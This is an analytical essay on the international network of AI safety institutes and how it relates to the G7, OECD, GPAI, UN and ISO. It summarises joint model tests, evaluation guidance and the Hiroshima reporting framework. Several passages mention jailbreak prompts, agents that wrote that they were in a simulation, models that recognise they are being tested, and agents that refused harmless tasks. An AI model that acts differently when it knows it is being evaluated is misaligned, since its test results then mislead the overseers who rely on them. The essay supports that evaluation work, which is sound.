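# How the international network of AI safety institutes should relate to the G7, OECD, GPAI, UN and ISO

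## What the Network is and which bodies it works among

The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (the Network) is a group of ten public bodies, nine national and one from the European Union, that test advanced AI systems and study their risks. It was formed in 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. It is based on statements of intent, not a treaty, and has no authority over AI companies. When its members first met, at least six other international bodies were already working on AI: the Group of Seven (G7), the Group of Twenty (G20), the Global Partnership on AI (GPAI), the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the United Nations (UN).

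Shortly before that first meeting, Gregory Allen and Georgia Adamson of the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) in Washington asked the members how the Network differs from existing initiatives, whether and how it will engage with them, and for what purpose (*The AI Safety Institute International Network*, 2024). These questions matter because all these bodies need time from the same people, whom the two researchers described as a small, though growing, community of government staff who can credibly claim expertise in AI governance and safety.

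CSIS recommended that the Network avoid repeating other organisations' work and offer them technical skill, since many of the other initiatives are staffed by diplomats, few of whom could turn a principle into a test. This is a sensible start, but it leaves open how the Network should provide that skill. An institute could help the G7 or ISO by answering occasional queries, taking a permanent seat or making its work part of theirs, and each arrangement would take a different amount of the same officials' time. CSIS also wanted the United States to lead the Network, an aim the other nine members need not share.

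### What an AI safety institute does

An AI safety institute is a government or government-mandated office that tests advanced AI systems and researches their risks. Its main activity is evaluation, a structured test of what a system can do or how it behaves. Testers might give a model a series of hacking tasks and record how many it completes. *Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes* (Araujo, Fort and Guest, 2024) compared the British, American and Japanese institutes and found that all three were technical bodies inside government, had mandates limited to the safety of advanced AI, and lacked regulatory powers. Besides evaluating systems, they did research, worked on standards, and cooperated with industry and other governments.

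In practice, an institute differs from a regulator in how it gets access to models. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) receives models before release under voluntary agreements with developers. It has no legal power to compel a company to share one, as Cavanaugh and Camilleri point out in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (2026), and it relies on the goodwill of the companies it tests. AISI also states in *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) that it does not wish to mandate requirements for developers.

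Events in autumn 2026 tested this arrangement. According to The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*, AISI disclosed in September that no organisation outside the United States had access to Mythos 5.1, a model from the American developer Anthropic. According to reports the same month, the White House asked Anthropic and OpenAI to withhold new models from British testers until a US review was complete. In October the British AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, confirmed that the institute was evaluating the latest generation of models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. AISI had to negotiate for access because, unlike a regulator, it could not make access a condition of selling in Britain.

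Most AI safety institutes test AI systems but do not prescribe safety standards, so CSIS's comparison with car safety needs a correction. CSIS offered the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, which crash-tests cars and publishes their ratings, as a model of what an institute might become. But that agency also prescribes national safety standards, as ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) notes in drawing the opposite lesson from the example.

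The EU AI Office is the exception. It belongs to the Network, and one of its units does much of what an institute does, including evaluating general-purpose models. But the Office also enforces the EU AI Act, and Araujo and colleagues say its mandate covers the whole AI market in the Union. When CSIS sorted the members' stated functions into nine types, such as research, testing and forming consortia of experts, only the EU had a regulatory role. A testing method that the other nine members regard as only advice could therefore end up in the codes of practice that the AI Office draws up for developers. CSIS gave this prospect as a reason for the United States to keep its seat.

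### From Seoul to the present Network

By mid-2024, institutes had begun to work together in pairs. The United States and Britain signed a memorandum in April, and Britain formed further partnerships with Canada and France. Governments moved towards a larger group at the AI Seoul Summit, the second in a series of intergovernmental meetings on AI, where they issued the Seoul Statement of Intent toward International Cooperation on AI Safety Science on 21 May 2024. They promised "complementarity and interoperability" between their institutes. They listed only possible activities, such as coordinating research, sharing information and developing evaluations jointly. They set no goals and left leadership and voting open, so by default the members were equals who acted by consensus or opted in.

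Germany and Italy signed at Seoul but did not become members. In September 2024 the US government announced that Kenya would complete the group instead. The ten members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. Germany and Italy, both G7 countries, therefore take part only through the EU. The Network has one African member and none from Latin America.

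The members launched the Network in San Francisco on 21 November 2024. In their mission statement, published under the name of the International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024), they described themselves as "technical organisations" and the Network as a forum for technical expertise. They chose four areas of work:

- research on the risks and capabilities of advanced AI, with results shared where appropriate;
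- testing, including common practices and joint exercises;
- guidance, such as shared ways to interpret test results;
- inclusion, by which they meant giving countries in all regions and at all levels of development access to information and tools.

CSIS had urged the Network's members to explain in as much detail as possible how the Network would relate to other international organisations, but in their mission statement they named none of the six bodies and promised only to collaborate "broadly with partners".

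The ten offices share a label but differ considerably. The American one sits inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal measurement and standards agency. The British one is part of a government department. Singapore's grew out of a university research centre, and South Korea's out of a public research institute for electronics and telecommunications. In late 2024 Australia and Kenya had yet to say whether they would create an institute, which probably explains why the mission statement refers to "institutes and offices". These differences affect the Network's relations with other bodies. An institute inside a standards agency has colleagues who already deal with ISO, while one inside a university may have to build those contacts itself.

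In December 2025 the members met again in San Diego, alongside NeurIPS, a large academic conference on AI, and gave the Network its present name. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* presented the change as a renewed focus on the science of measurement and announced that Britain would become Network Coordinator. The government described the role as helping to shape rigorous approaches to measuring AI. This is a more limited role than running a secretariat, the permanent staff who organise a body's meetings, records and follow-up. The same ten members met in Seoul in July 2026 and completed their first best-practice guidance.

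The Network dropped "safety" from its name after some of its members had done the same. Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute in February 2025. France's member is the National Institute for AI Evaluation and Security (INESIA). Canada and Singapore still call theirs AI safety institutes.

The American member began as the US AI Safety Institute. On 3 June 2025 the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), as MeriTalk reported in *Commerce Dept. Ditches ‘Safety’ in AISI Rebrand*. It is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), probably because President Trump signed an order in late September 2026 directing federal agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" (Tom's Hardware, *Trump tells federal agencies to use the term 'Super Intelligence'*,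 2026). AISI was using the new name for its American partner by 12 October.

This second renaming changed the agency's vocabulary more than its work. The tasks on the agency's page, NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, match those of June 2025 almost line for line, with "SI" in place of "AI". One task, which bears directly on the Network's relations with other bodies, is to represent US interests abroad, "guard against burdensome and unnecessary regulation of American technologies by foreign governments", and help secure American dominance of international standards. The EU AI Office, also a Network member, is one of the foreign regulators in question.

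### The six other bodies

The G7's members are Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States, and the EU also takes part. The group has no permanent secretariat, and the country holding the yearly presidency sets the agenda. Under Japan's presidency in 2023, the G7 produced the Hiroshima code of conduct, a voluntary code for organisations that develop advanced AI.

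The OECD is an intergovernmental organisation in Paris with nearly forty members, most of them high-income democracies. It collects data, compares national policies and issues recommendations through standing committees and a large permanent staff. Its 2019 AI Principles gave governments an early common text, and the OECD now helps the G7 put the Hiroshima code into practice.

GPAI began in 2020 as a separate partnership in which governments worked with experts from universities, companies and civil society on practical AI projects. In 2024 its members merged it with the OECD's AI work. The Network can therefore deal with the OECD and GPAI together, although GPAI includes some countries outside the OECD.

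The UN, which has 193 member states, took up AI later. In the Global Digital Compact of September 2024, its members agreed to create a scientific panel on AI and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The panel has 40 researchers from different disciplines and regions. It published its first assessment on 1 July 2026, the week before the first Dialogue in Geneva, according to *AI Will Affect Everyone's Future. Its Governance Can't Belong to a Few* (Finlay, 2026).

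ISO is a federation of national standards bodies. These bodies nominate experts to draft formal technical standards, then vote to adopt them. Much of the AI work takes place in a committee that ISO shares with the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC). ISO standards are voluntary by default, but many laws and contracts require compliance with them.

The G20 includes the G7 countries, the EU, the African Union and large emerging economies such as Brazil, China and India. Like the G7, it has a yearly presidency and no permanent secretariat. In 2019 it adopted AI principles that drew on the OECD's. Britain holds the presidency in 2027.

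| Body | Members | Legal force | Main AI output | Working pace | Who takes part |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Network | Nine countries and the EU | None | Joint tests and guidance on evaluation | First best-practice guidance 20 months after launch | Technical staff of institutes |
| G7 | Seven countries, with the EU | Political commitment; the code is voluntary | Hiroshima code of conduct | Yearly presidency; agreed the code within one | Leaders, ministers and diplomats |
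| OECD | Nearly forty countries | Recommendations, not binding | AI Principles; policy data and analysis | Continuous, through committees and staff | Policy officials and analysts |
| GPAI | OECD members and some others | None | Expert reports and projects | Yearly programmes of work | Governments and outside experts |
| UN | 193 states | AI resolutions are not binding | Scientific assessments; Global Dialogue | First assessment 21 months after states agreed to create the panel | Diplomats; scientists on the panel |
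| ISO | National standards bodies | Voluntary unless a law or contract adopts the standard | Formal standards | Often about three years for a standard | Experts from industry, government and research |
| G20 | 19 countries, the EU and the African Union | Political commitment | AI Principles | Yearly presidency | Leaders, ministers and diplomats |

The clearest difference between these bodies, shown in the last column, is that only the Network consists of offices whose regular business is to test the most capable models. The Network has few other advantages. It lacks the wide membership, the authority of heads of government and the recognised procedure for adopting standards that other bodies have. The bodies differ little in legal force, since none of them makes binding rules on AI. They also differ less in pace than the UN's reputation for slowness suggests. The UN's panel needed about as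 long to publish a first assessment as the Network needed for its first best-practice guidance, although the Network had published results from joint tests in the meantime.

### How crowded the field is

The best-known measure of the crowding comes from *Governing AI for Humanity*, published on 19 September 2024 by an advisory body that the UN Secretary-General had set up in October 2023. The report counts how many of seven prominent AI initiatives from outside the UN each country had joined. The seven were the OECD and G20 principles, a GPAI ministerial declaration, a G7 ministers' statement, the group that drafted the Council of Europe's AI convention, and the declarations from the first two AI summits, at Bletchley Park and Seoul.

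Seven states were party to all seven initiatives, only 14 had joined five or more, and 118 of the UN's 193 members had joined none. Membership differed sharply by region. All 29 countries in the UN's Western European and Others group had joined at least one initiative, while 48 of the 54 African states and 44 of the 54 in Asia and the Pacific had joined none.

The figure of seven usually gets too much weight. The seven states are the members of the G7, and because the sample included a G7 statement, no other country could have been party to everything in it. The count of 118 absent countries is more informative, though it also depends on the method, since the advisory body left out UN and regional instruments and did not count a country merely because it belonged to the EU or the African Union. Some of the absent countries do have an AI sector. Slides that accompany the UN's *Governing AI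 for Humanity* list nine of the 118 among the world's top 60 AI nations.

Five of the Network's ten members (Canada, France, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States) are in the group of seven. Their governments have to follow all of these processes as well as the Network. The count covers only signatures, so it doesn't measure how much work this involves. A minister may need one afternoon to sign a summit declaration, while a code that companies are supposed to report on needs staff for years.

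Much has changed since September 2024, although the World Economic Forum's *The UN has moved to close the gap in AI governance* (2025) still presented the count of seven as current a year later. The Network did not yet exist when the advisory body drew its sample, and the new UN bodies now give every state some place in an international discussion of AI. Governments have also kept forming new groups. In autumn 2026, some 20 countries and the EU, led by Norway and Finland, jointly called for measures to control frontier AI, the systems at or near the most capable level of their time. Chatham House's *Can the UK drive middle power coordination on AI?* (2026) lists Australia, Canada and Singapore among the signatories and remarks on Britain's absence. Several Network members had therefore joined an initiative that Britain, the Network's coordinator, had not.

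More international bodies may be created. On 13 October 2026, around 400 scientists called for one that would set standards for containing dangerous AI systems and keep a register of serious incidents, according to Report's *Scientists call for international body to oversee advanced AI* (2026). On the same day, Britain and Canada renewed a bilateral partnership. The Cabinet Office's *UK-Canada renewed AI security partnership* (2026) lists evaluation practice, coordinated evaluations and technical standards among the partnership's subjects. The two countries also work on all three in the Network.

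### Harmful duplication and useful overlap

When two bodies work on the same subject, they may waste effort or they may check each other's work. Formal standards are the clearest example of waste. By the UN advisory body's count, ISO, the IEC and two other standards organisations together had three AI standards in 2018 and 117 by the middle of 2024. They had no agreed definitions even for basic terms such as "fairness", "safety" and "transparency", so two products could each meet a transparency standard and have almost nothing in common. A company that sells in many countries may then have to prove the same thing several times without its customers learning anything more. Araujo and colleagues report that critics have made a similar complaint about the institutes, whose work on standards may repeat what standards bodies already do.

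There is also a reasonable case for letting these bodies overlap. In *Network architecture for global AI policy*, Kerry, Meltzer and colleagues (2025) compare international AI governance to the internet, where spare routes keep traffic moving when one fails. They concede that some efforts will duplicate others, but say this creates natural experiments in which some bodies succeed and some fail. Events in 2026 lend them some support. ABC News reported in November that the American centre had stopped publishing its research, and the loss would have been far greater if it had been the only testing institute. But a second committee takes experts away from the first, while a spare internet route does no harm when idle. Someone also needs to compare the results of the experiments and close the bodies that fail, which seldom happens with international bodies.

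The Network's guidance of July 2026 shows how overlap can be useful. AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) explains that the Network's ten members built on existing guidance on evaluating AI models from NIST, the US standards agency, instead of writing a rival to it. They added recommendations to the NIST document, AI 800-2, for third-party evaluators, the outside organisations that test models on behalf of others. One addition concerns capability elicitation, the effort an evaluator makes, through prompts, tools and settings, to bring out a model's best performance. Two teams that put different amounts of effort into it can reach different verdicts on the same model. Evaluators who already follow NIST's guidance can adopt the new advice without starting again.

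## What the Network produces

The Network's members carried out three joint tests between October 2024 and July 2025 and published the results. In 2026 they turned to written advice on how to test. This work requires people who can run a model, read its output and work out why two teams got different results.

### The pilot: one model, three sets of scores

In October and November 2024 the American, British and Singaporean institutes each tested Meta's Llama-3.1 405B, a model that anyone could download. They used three public benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions put to many models. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models* concedes that at least two of the three were probably too easy to tell strong models apart. The members accepted this because they were more interested in learning about joint testing than in the model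 itself.

One benchmark, GSM8K, consists of school mathematics problems. All three teams showed the model eight worked examples and asked it to reason step by step, and the American and Singaporean teams used the same examples. Yet Singapore's first score was 89.9%, against 94.8% for Britain and 96.4% for the United States. The teams exchanged code, read the transcripts together and traced the gap to differences in how their test software picked the final answer out of the model's text and how much text it let the model write. Fixing these differences raised Singapore's score to 96.2%.

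The gap was wider on SQuAD2.0, a reading test that also checks whether a model invents answers, because the passage doesn't answer some of the questions. The model scored 73.3 out of 100 in Britain's test, 77.5 in Singapore's and 82.7 in the American one. Nobody had made a mistake here. The American team had asked for step-by-step reasoning and spent extra time refining its instructions, while the other two gave the model basic ones. The teams had no reason to remove this gap, since how much effort to put into prompting depends on what the tester wants to know. They looked instead at the range of scores across different ways of prompting.

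Only the American team ran the remaining benchmark, which covers fourteen languages. The model did best in English and far worse in Yoruba and Swahili. But the team's worked examples were all in English, and the members concluded that they needed native speakers to make such a test fairer.

### The multilingual test

Singapore, Japan and the United Kingdom led the next exercise, which the members presented in Paris in February 2025 in *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* (International Network of AI Safety Institutes, 2025). The full report, *Multilingual Joint Testing Exercise* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026), lists nine participants, which are all the Network's members except the United States.

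The teams began with 699 prompts on privacy, intellectual property, violent crime, non-violent crime and jailbreaking (tricking a model into ignoring its safety rules). They produced more than 6,000 translations in nine languages, including French, Japanese, Telugu and Kiswahili. Singapore then ran two downloadable models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2, in those languages and in English. Another model rated whether each answer was acceptable, and institute staff checked the ratings in the languages they knew.

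Human reviewers judged 85.1% of one model's answers acceptable on average, and 73.7% of the other's. The report does not state which model was which. Most languages scored slightly below English, and all were within about 10 to 15 points of it. The models were weakest against jailbreaking, where at least one fell to about 50% in Japanese, Korean and Kiswahili. On privacy, English scored below the best other language, by about 8 points for one model and 14 for the other.

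In the exercise, an automatic judge disagreed with the human reviewers on 18.9% of answers in Japanese, 15.0% in Telugu and 10.6% in Mandarin. This usually happened when an answer opened with a warning but then gave the harmful help anyway, which the judge often marked as safe. An evaluator who relied on the judge alone could think a model safer than it was, and by a different margin in each language.

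Translation did not make the tests equivalent either. The Canadian team, which handled Cantonese, noticed that a prompt about copying T. S. Eliot's *The Waste Land* did not test for misuse in Canada, where the copyright had expired in 2016. The team also translated only part of the prompts. Most languages had few reviewers, and the reported scores come from a single run, although trial repeats in English and Japanese gave consistent results.

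### The agent test

In July 2025 the same nine members published tests of agents, AI systems that carry out multi-step tasks with tools such as email or web search. *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes one strand on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, led by Singapore, and one on cybersecurity, led by Britain.

For the first strand, the teams prepared 156 tasks in each of nine languages, with simulated tools. Some tasks were openly criminal. Others were harmless but contained a trap, such as a request to post messages from a file in which one message included a password. One agent passed 46% of the tasks on average (33% to 57% across languages), and the other passed 23% (14% to 35%). Models had reached about 99% in the best category of the earlier chat-based test. Seah and colleagues take this gap as a sign that agents are harder to make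 safe, but warn that the models and tasks differed between the two exercises.

The pass rates also call for caution because, on harmless tasks, the teams failed agents that refused the work or could not operate the tools. In English, about 30% of the harmless tasks ended in execution failures. A pass rate of 23% therefore does not mean that an agent did harm in the other 77% of cases, since some of those failures were due to incompetence. The French team addressed part of this problem by giving the judge new instructions to check whether the agent's tools had failed.

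Depending on the language, one judge model disagreed with human reviewers on 15% to 36% of tasks, and the other on 23% to 41%. Some agents also wrote that they were in a simulation, so they may behave differently elsewhere. South Korea's team found that changing the temperature, a setting that controls how random a model's output is, had no significant effect on safety. It also found that larger models generally passed more often than smaller ones, with one unexplained exception.

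Fewer members could run the cybersecurity tests. The EU AI Office was one of only three that did, according to the European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise* (2025). In *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*, Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026) recorded each member's role in all three exercises and found a similar division of labour, in which the institutes that led an exercise also ran the models. Kenya's staff annotated answers in the multilingual test and wrote new fraud tasks and tools for the agent test, but Adan and colleagues found no record that they ran a model. If another international body asked the Network for a test, it would in practice be asking a few institutes, especially Singapore's and Britain's.

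In November 2026, Adan and colleagues counted only these three published exercises, so the members had apparently gone more than a year without another. Smaller groups have continued testing. According to Singapore AISI's *Singapore AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge 2026*, Singapore and South Korea tested agents on 12 realistic office and customer-service tasks and found that an agent could complete a task and still mishandle the data.

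These exercises are useful to a government that has received a test result and wants to know how far to trust it. They are much less useful for finding out whether the newest model is dangerous, because the first two exercises used models that anyone could download, and the members kept the individual results of the later two anonymous.

### Agreement and open questions in February 2026

After their San Diego meeting the members set down what they had agreed on, in UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*. The list has eight points. Evaluators should:

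- state what an evaluation is for before they run it;
- report their methods fully enough for others to repeat the work;
- decide whether they are measuring a model's best performance or its performance in ordinary use, and choose settings to match;
- check quality throughout, for instance by reading transcripts;
- describe each evaluation separately;
- make the main findings clear to people who are not specialists;
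- give estimates of uncertainty and test under realistic conditions;
- consider different languages and cultures.

Several of these points follow from the joint tests. The pilot had shown why methods need full reporting, and the multilingual test had shown why language matters. Few evaluators would object to any of the eight points. The harder matters are among the five questions the members left open. They had not settled whether every evaluation needs a risk model, an account of how the measured ability could lead to real harm. They also had not agreed on what evaluators should put first when money and staff are short, how much they should publish, how flexible report templates should be, or how to test a whole AI system rather than the model inside it.

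The question about risk models matters most to other international bodies. Without a risk model, a high score on a hacking test shows only that an AI model is good at the test, and a minister still has to guess what the score means for public safety.

### The guidance of July 2026

The members' first joint guidance is *Best Practice* (2026), published under the Network's initials, NAAIMES. It covers automated evaluations of language models, in which software, often another language model, grades the answers. It focuses mainly on existing capability tests because new evaluators will probably start with those.

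Under the guidance, evaluators should first decide why they need the evaluation and define exactly what it should measure, such as the ability to answer graduate-level science questions. They should then choose a benchmark. The members advise checking whether the benchmark measures that ability, whether it is too easy or too hard, and whether the model may have seen the questions in training.

The members say that answers should always be graded the same way for every model in a comparison, but that the way they are generated may differ, including the prompt and the model's settings. A prompt that works well for one model may work badly for another, so an evaluator who wants to measure each model's best performance has to adapt it. This distinction would have settled the argument over the pilot's reading test, where the teams had defensible reasons for generating answers in different ways.

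During capability elicitation, the effort to bring out a model's best performance, an evaluator who keeps adjusting the prompt until the score rises may end up with a prompt that works only on the questions used to adjust it. The members therefore recommend dividing the questions into three separate groups: two to five questions for first experiments, 70–80% of the total for adjusting the prompt and settings, and 20–30% held back for the final score. They call these shares a rule of thumb.

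Evaluators should start with small trial runs and keep complete logs, including the model's version, the company that hosted it, the code and every setting. They should also read transcripts for signs of problems. The model may have found the answers online or recognised that it was in a test, or the hosting company may have served a degraded version of it.

Much of this comes from NIST AI 800-2. The members adopted its design principles of comparability, realism and cost control, and they refer readers to it for detail on choosing benchmarks, adjusting settings and writing code. Their additions draw on other members' work. The three-way division of questions comes from Britain's institute, and some of the advice on automatic judges comes from a Singaporean testing kit. The guidance therefore contains little new method, but it adds the agreement of ten public bodies on methods that one or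 two of them had already published. The United States supplied the base text, although its institute apparently did not take part in the group's last two joint tests. The members link to an initial public draft of that text, which NIST could still change.

### A worked example

Suppose two institutes put the same 200 computer security questions to the same model. All figures here are illustrative. Institute A uses a plain prompt, gives the model one attempt at each question, and grades with a program that accepts only answers matching the expected wording. Institute B refines its prompt, allows five attempts at each question, and has another model grade the answers. It counts a question as passed if any attempt succeeds. A reports a pass rate of 52% and B reports 81%.

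Because both kept full logs, as the guidance recommends, they can examine the differences one at a time. They start with scoring, where the guidance allows no variation, and have people check the grades. A's program had rejected eight correct answers because of their wording, and B's judge had passed 12 questions it should have failed. With these errors corrected, the rates are 56% for A and 75% for B.

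B counts a question as passed if the model answers it correctly in any of five attempts. If a model answers a question correctly three times in ten, its chance of at least one success in five independent attempts is 1 − 0.7⁵, or about 83%. B's method therefore passes the model on many questions it usually gets wrong. When B counts only first attempts, its rate falls to 63%. A then repeats its test with B's prompt and gets 62%.

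| Comparison (illustrative figures) | Institute A | Institute B | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| As first reported | 52% | 81% | 29 points |
| Same scoring | 56% | 75% | 19 points |
| Same scoring, one attempt | 56% | 63% | 7 points |
| Same scoring, one attempt, same prompt | 62% | 63% | 1 point |

Differences in scoring account for ten points of the original gap, the number of attempts for twelve and the prompt for six. The remaining point is probably chance. Only the scoring differences came from mistakes. A's corrected 56% is a fair estimate of what an ordinary user gets on the first try, and B's corrected 75% is closer to what a persistent attacker could get. Each institute should therefore have said which of these it wanted to measure.

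If B's staff refined the prompt on the same 200 questions, the six-point gain might not carry over to new ones. Under the members' rule of thumb, they would have held back about 50 questions for the final score. But a pass rate of around 60% on 50 questions has a margin of error of roughly 14 points either way, too wide to confirm a six-point gain. With a small test, more protection against overfitting means less precision, and the guidance leaves the choice to the evaluator.

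### Papers by single members

Individual members have taken up most of the open questions from February in their own papers, which do not commit the other members. France's paper, for example, is about setting priorities when resources are scarce.

Singapore AISI's contribution, *How should evaluators test AI systems (as opposed to models)?* (2026), starts from the fact that people use models through products that add their own data, filters and tools. A model that invents facts may get a historical date wrong, but in a customer-service system it may invent a refund policy, and an agent may then pay the refund. Singapore AISI recommends testing the whole product under realistic conditions and checking the steps an agent took as well as the outcome. To set pass marks, it suggests naming some failures that are unacceptable however rarely they occur, and otherwise comparing the system with an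 earlier version, a similar system or a human.

This advice works against the Network's main aim, because the more closely a test fits one hospital's or bank's system, the less its result can be compared with results from other systems. Singapore AISI acknowledges the problem and calls for shared reporting standards, which do not yet exist.

The Canadian institute argues for as much openness as possible in *What information should AI evaluators share?*, published on the website of ISED, the Canadian industry department. It says an evaluator should at least disclose the purpose of the test, the method, the exact model and settings, the uncertainty of the result and any conflict of interest. To show why uncertainty matters, the institute gives the example of a model that gets 83 of 100 questions right. Its score on similar questions could plausibly be anywhere from 74% to 89%, so another model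 that gets 87 right may be no better.

The institute would withhold three things from the public: dangerous technical content, methods for breaking a model's safeguards, and a large share of the test questions, which developers might otherwise use in training. It suggests that evaluators could pass safeguard-breaking methods securely to developers and to the Network's members, and that the members are well placed to hold secret test sets. Handling this material would give the Network a function no open forum could perform, but it would require more trust than the members may have. Thurnherr (2025), in *Which Information should the UK and US AISI share*, argued that the British and American institutes should share some kinds of information with the Network, withhold others and decide the rest case by case.

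### What the narrower focus leaves out

The Network's members wrote the July guidance for third-party evaluators who work for governments and businesses, according to the Australian Department of Industry's *Best practice for automated evaluation of large language models* (2026). It does not bind anyone, including the members, and it is not a formal standard because no recognised standards body has adopted it. It could still gain some force indirectly. The members point out that the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires evaluations to be valid and reproducible, and a developer could use the guidance to work out how to meet that requirement.

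So far there are only small signs of use outside the Network. *Emerging Practices for Multilingual Evaluations for CBRN and Advanced Cyber Risks* (2026), a brief on chemical, biological and cyber risks from the industry body Frontier Model Forum, cites the multilingual test as evidence of how safeguards behave outside English, though citing the findings is far short of adopting the method.

The Network's agenda was once wider. According to NIST, members at the November 2024 launch discussed testing, risk assessment for advanced AI, and the risks of synthetic content, such as faked images and voices. MeriTalk reported more than $11 million in funding for research on synthetic content. Since the Network was renamed in December 2025, its members have presented measurement and evaluation as their common task.

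There is a good case for the change. Several of the diplomatic bodies can discuss faked images, but none of them could have found the parsing error in the pilot. A technical agenda also suits a group that includes both the EU's regulator and an American agency ordered to resist foreign regulation, because they can agree on how to count attempts without agreeing on what the law should require.

The first guidance's weakness is its narrow scope. The members excluded agents, although they had tested them jointly a year earlier. AISI says that agents will get particular attention in the next round. The members also excluded attacks on safeguards and studies of how much AI helps a person carry out a task, both of which are directly relevant to misuse. The same experts can eventually fill these gaps.

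A more serious omission is that the guidance does not cover the interpretation of results, even though the members' 2024 mission statement gave shared interpretation as an example of the guidance they would produce. Elected governments should decide what score on a hacking or biology test should delay a model's release, but they can't decide well without people who know what the score means. The Network could provide that technical expertise, without setting the limit itself, by stating which conclusions a given result does and does not support. Singapore AISI's suggestions for pass marks show that an institute can do this for a single product. Until the members do it together for the most dangerous capabilities, the narrower focus makes the Network better at producing test scores but leaves the interpretation to bodies that mostly cannot judge them.

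## The G7, the OECD and GPAI: a code of conduct that lacks tests

In its Hiroshima code of conduct, the G7 asks companies to test their advanced AI systems for dangerous abilities. The OECD publishes the companies' own accounts of how they do this. Neither body runs tests or checks whether the accounts are true. If the Network can help any diplomatic body, it should be able to help these two.

### How the G7 and the OECD divide the work

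At their Hiroshima summit in May 2023, the G7 leaders told their ministers to set up a process on generative AI with the OECD and GPAI. The G7 published the resulting code of conduct on 30 October. The code was largely American in origin. Kerry and colleagues trace it to voluntary commitments that the White House had obtained from leading developers. Habuka and Socol de la Osa, in *Enhancements and next steps for the G7 Hiroshima AI Process*, point out that the code also closely fits the G7 members' existing policies. This helps explain why the members agreed within months, and probably also why the text is so general.

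The leaders promised in the code to develop ways of monitoring it. Under Italy's presidency in 2024, the G7 gave that job to the OECD, according to the OECD's *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework*. The OECD drafted a questionnaire with the help of businesses, academics and civil society groups, then tested it on 20 organisations from 10 countries between July and September, according to the UK government's *Overview of the OECD pilot of the Hiroshima Artificial Intelligence Process*. Leading AI developers, which would have to answer the questions, also advised on the design, according to Business at OECD's *Statement on the G7 Hiroshima AI Process Reporting Framework* (2025).

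The OECD opened the reporting framework on 7 February 2025. It launched version 2.0 on 28 May 2026 in Paris, alongside a meeting of G7 digital ministers under the French presidency.

This arrangement suits a group without permanent staff. The G7 provides the political agreement, and the OECD provides staff who stay on when the presidency changes. Kerry and colleagues call the G7 an incubator and show that it had worked this way before. In 2016 Japan proposed that the G7 study AI, and the G7 passed the study to the OECD, which produced its AI Principles in 2019. The Hiroshima code has spread in a similar way. A Friends Group of 49 governments outside the G7 supports it, and the group adopted an action plan in Tokyo in March 2026, according to *Hiroshima AI Process*, a page by the Center for AI and Digital Policy (CAIDP), one of its civil society partners.

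### The eleven actions

The G7's *Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct for Organizations Developing Advanced AI Systems* contains eleven actions. Shortened, they ask developers to:

1. identify, evaluate and reduce risks throughout a system's life, including before release;
2. find and deal with vulnerabilities, incidents and patterns of misuse after release;
3. publish each system's capabilities, limits, and suitable and unsuitable uses;
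4. share information about risks and incidents with other developers, governments and researchers;
5. adopt and disclose policies for managing risk;
6. protect models and data against theft, intrusion and disloyal staff;
7. help users recognise AI-generated content, for instance through watermarks;
8. give priority to research that reduces risks;
9. give priority to AI that addresses problems such as climate change and disease;
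10. help to develop international technical standards, and use them where appropriate;
11. control the quality of training data and protect personal data and intellectual property.

In Action 1, the most detailed, the G7 calls for internal and independent external testing, in secure environments and at several points in development. It mentions red-teaming, in which testers act as attackers, and lists risks that developers should consider, such as help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, offensive hacking, interference with critical infrastructure, and models that copy themselves or train other models.

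The G7 does not name a test for any of these risks or say what result should worry a developer. The code is voluntary, and each jurisdiction may implement it in its own way.

### From questionnaire to publication

An organisation in an eligible jurisdiction starts by filling in an online form with seven sections. The sections cover risk evaluation, risk management and security, transparency, governance and incidents, the labelling of AI content, safety research, and wider social benefits. The OECD estimated that the form would take three to four hours, depending on how easily a company can collect the information.

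Most of the 39 questions in the first version called for free text. Version 2.0 has the same seven sections but combines tick boxes with written answers. According to the OECD (2026), it also separates companies that develop models from those that build applications and those that only use them, so that each can focus on the questions relevant to its role.

The organisation then declares that its answers are accurate to the best of its knowledge. In the OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0*, the rules give the OECD's secretariat three things to check:

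- the organisation is in an eligible jurisdiction;
- it has answered every question;
- the links and other supporting materials open.

The OECD secretariat does not assess the substance of a report. It publishes the report in full under the reporting organisation's name and may display that organisation's logo on its website. The OECD states that this listing is neither an endorsement nor a certificate of compliance with the code.

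Under the pilot rules, each organisation must report at least every 12 months. The OECD may remove an organisation that misses this deadline, ignores a request for more information, gives inaccurate answers or acts inconsistently with its report. Because the secretariat does not check the substance of reports, it would normally learn of a false answer only from someone else, such as a journalist, a former employee or a testing institute.

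### Who reports, and what the reports reveal

By the end of November 2026 the OECD had published 60 reports, 25 from 2025 and 35 from 2026. Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI reported in both years, while Meta and xAI reported in neither. The number of French organisations reporting rose from none to ten in the year of France's G7 presidency, which suggests that a host government can recruit participants. No British or Italian organisation reported in either year, although both countries belong to the G7.

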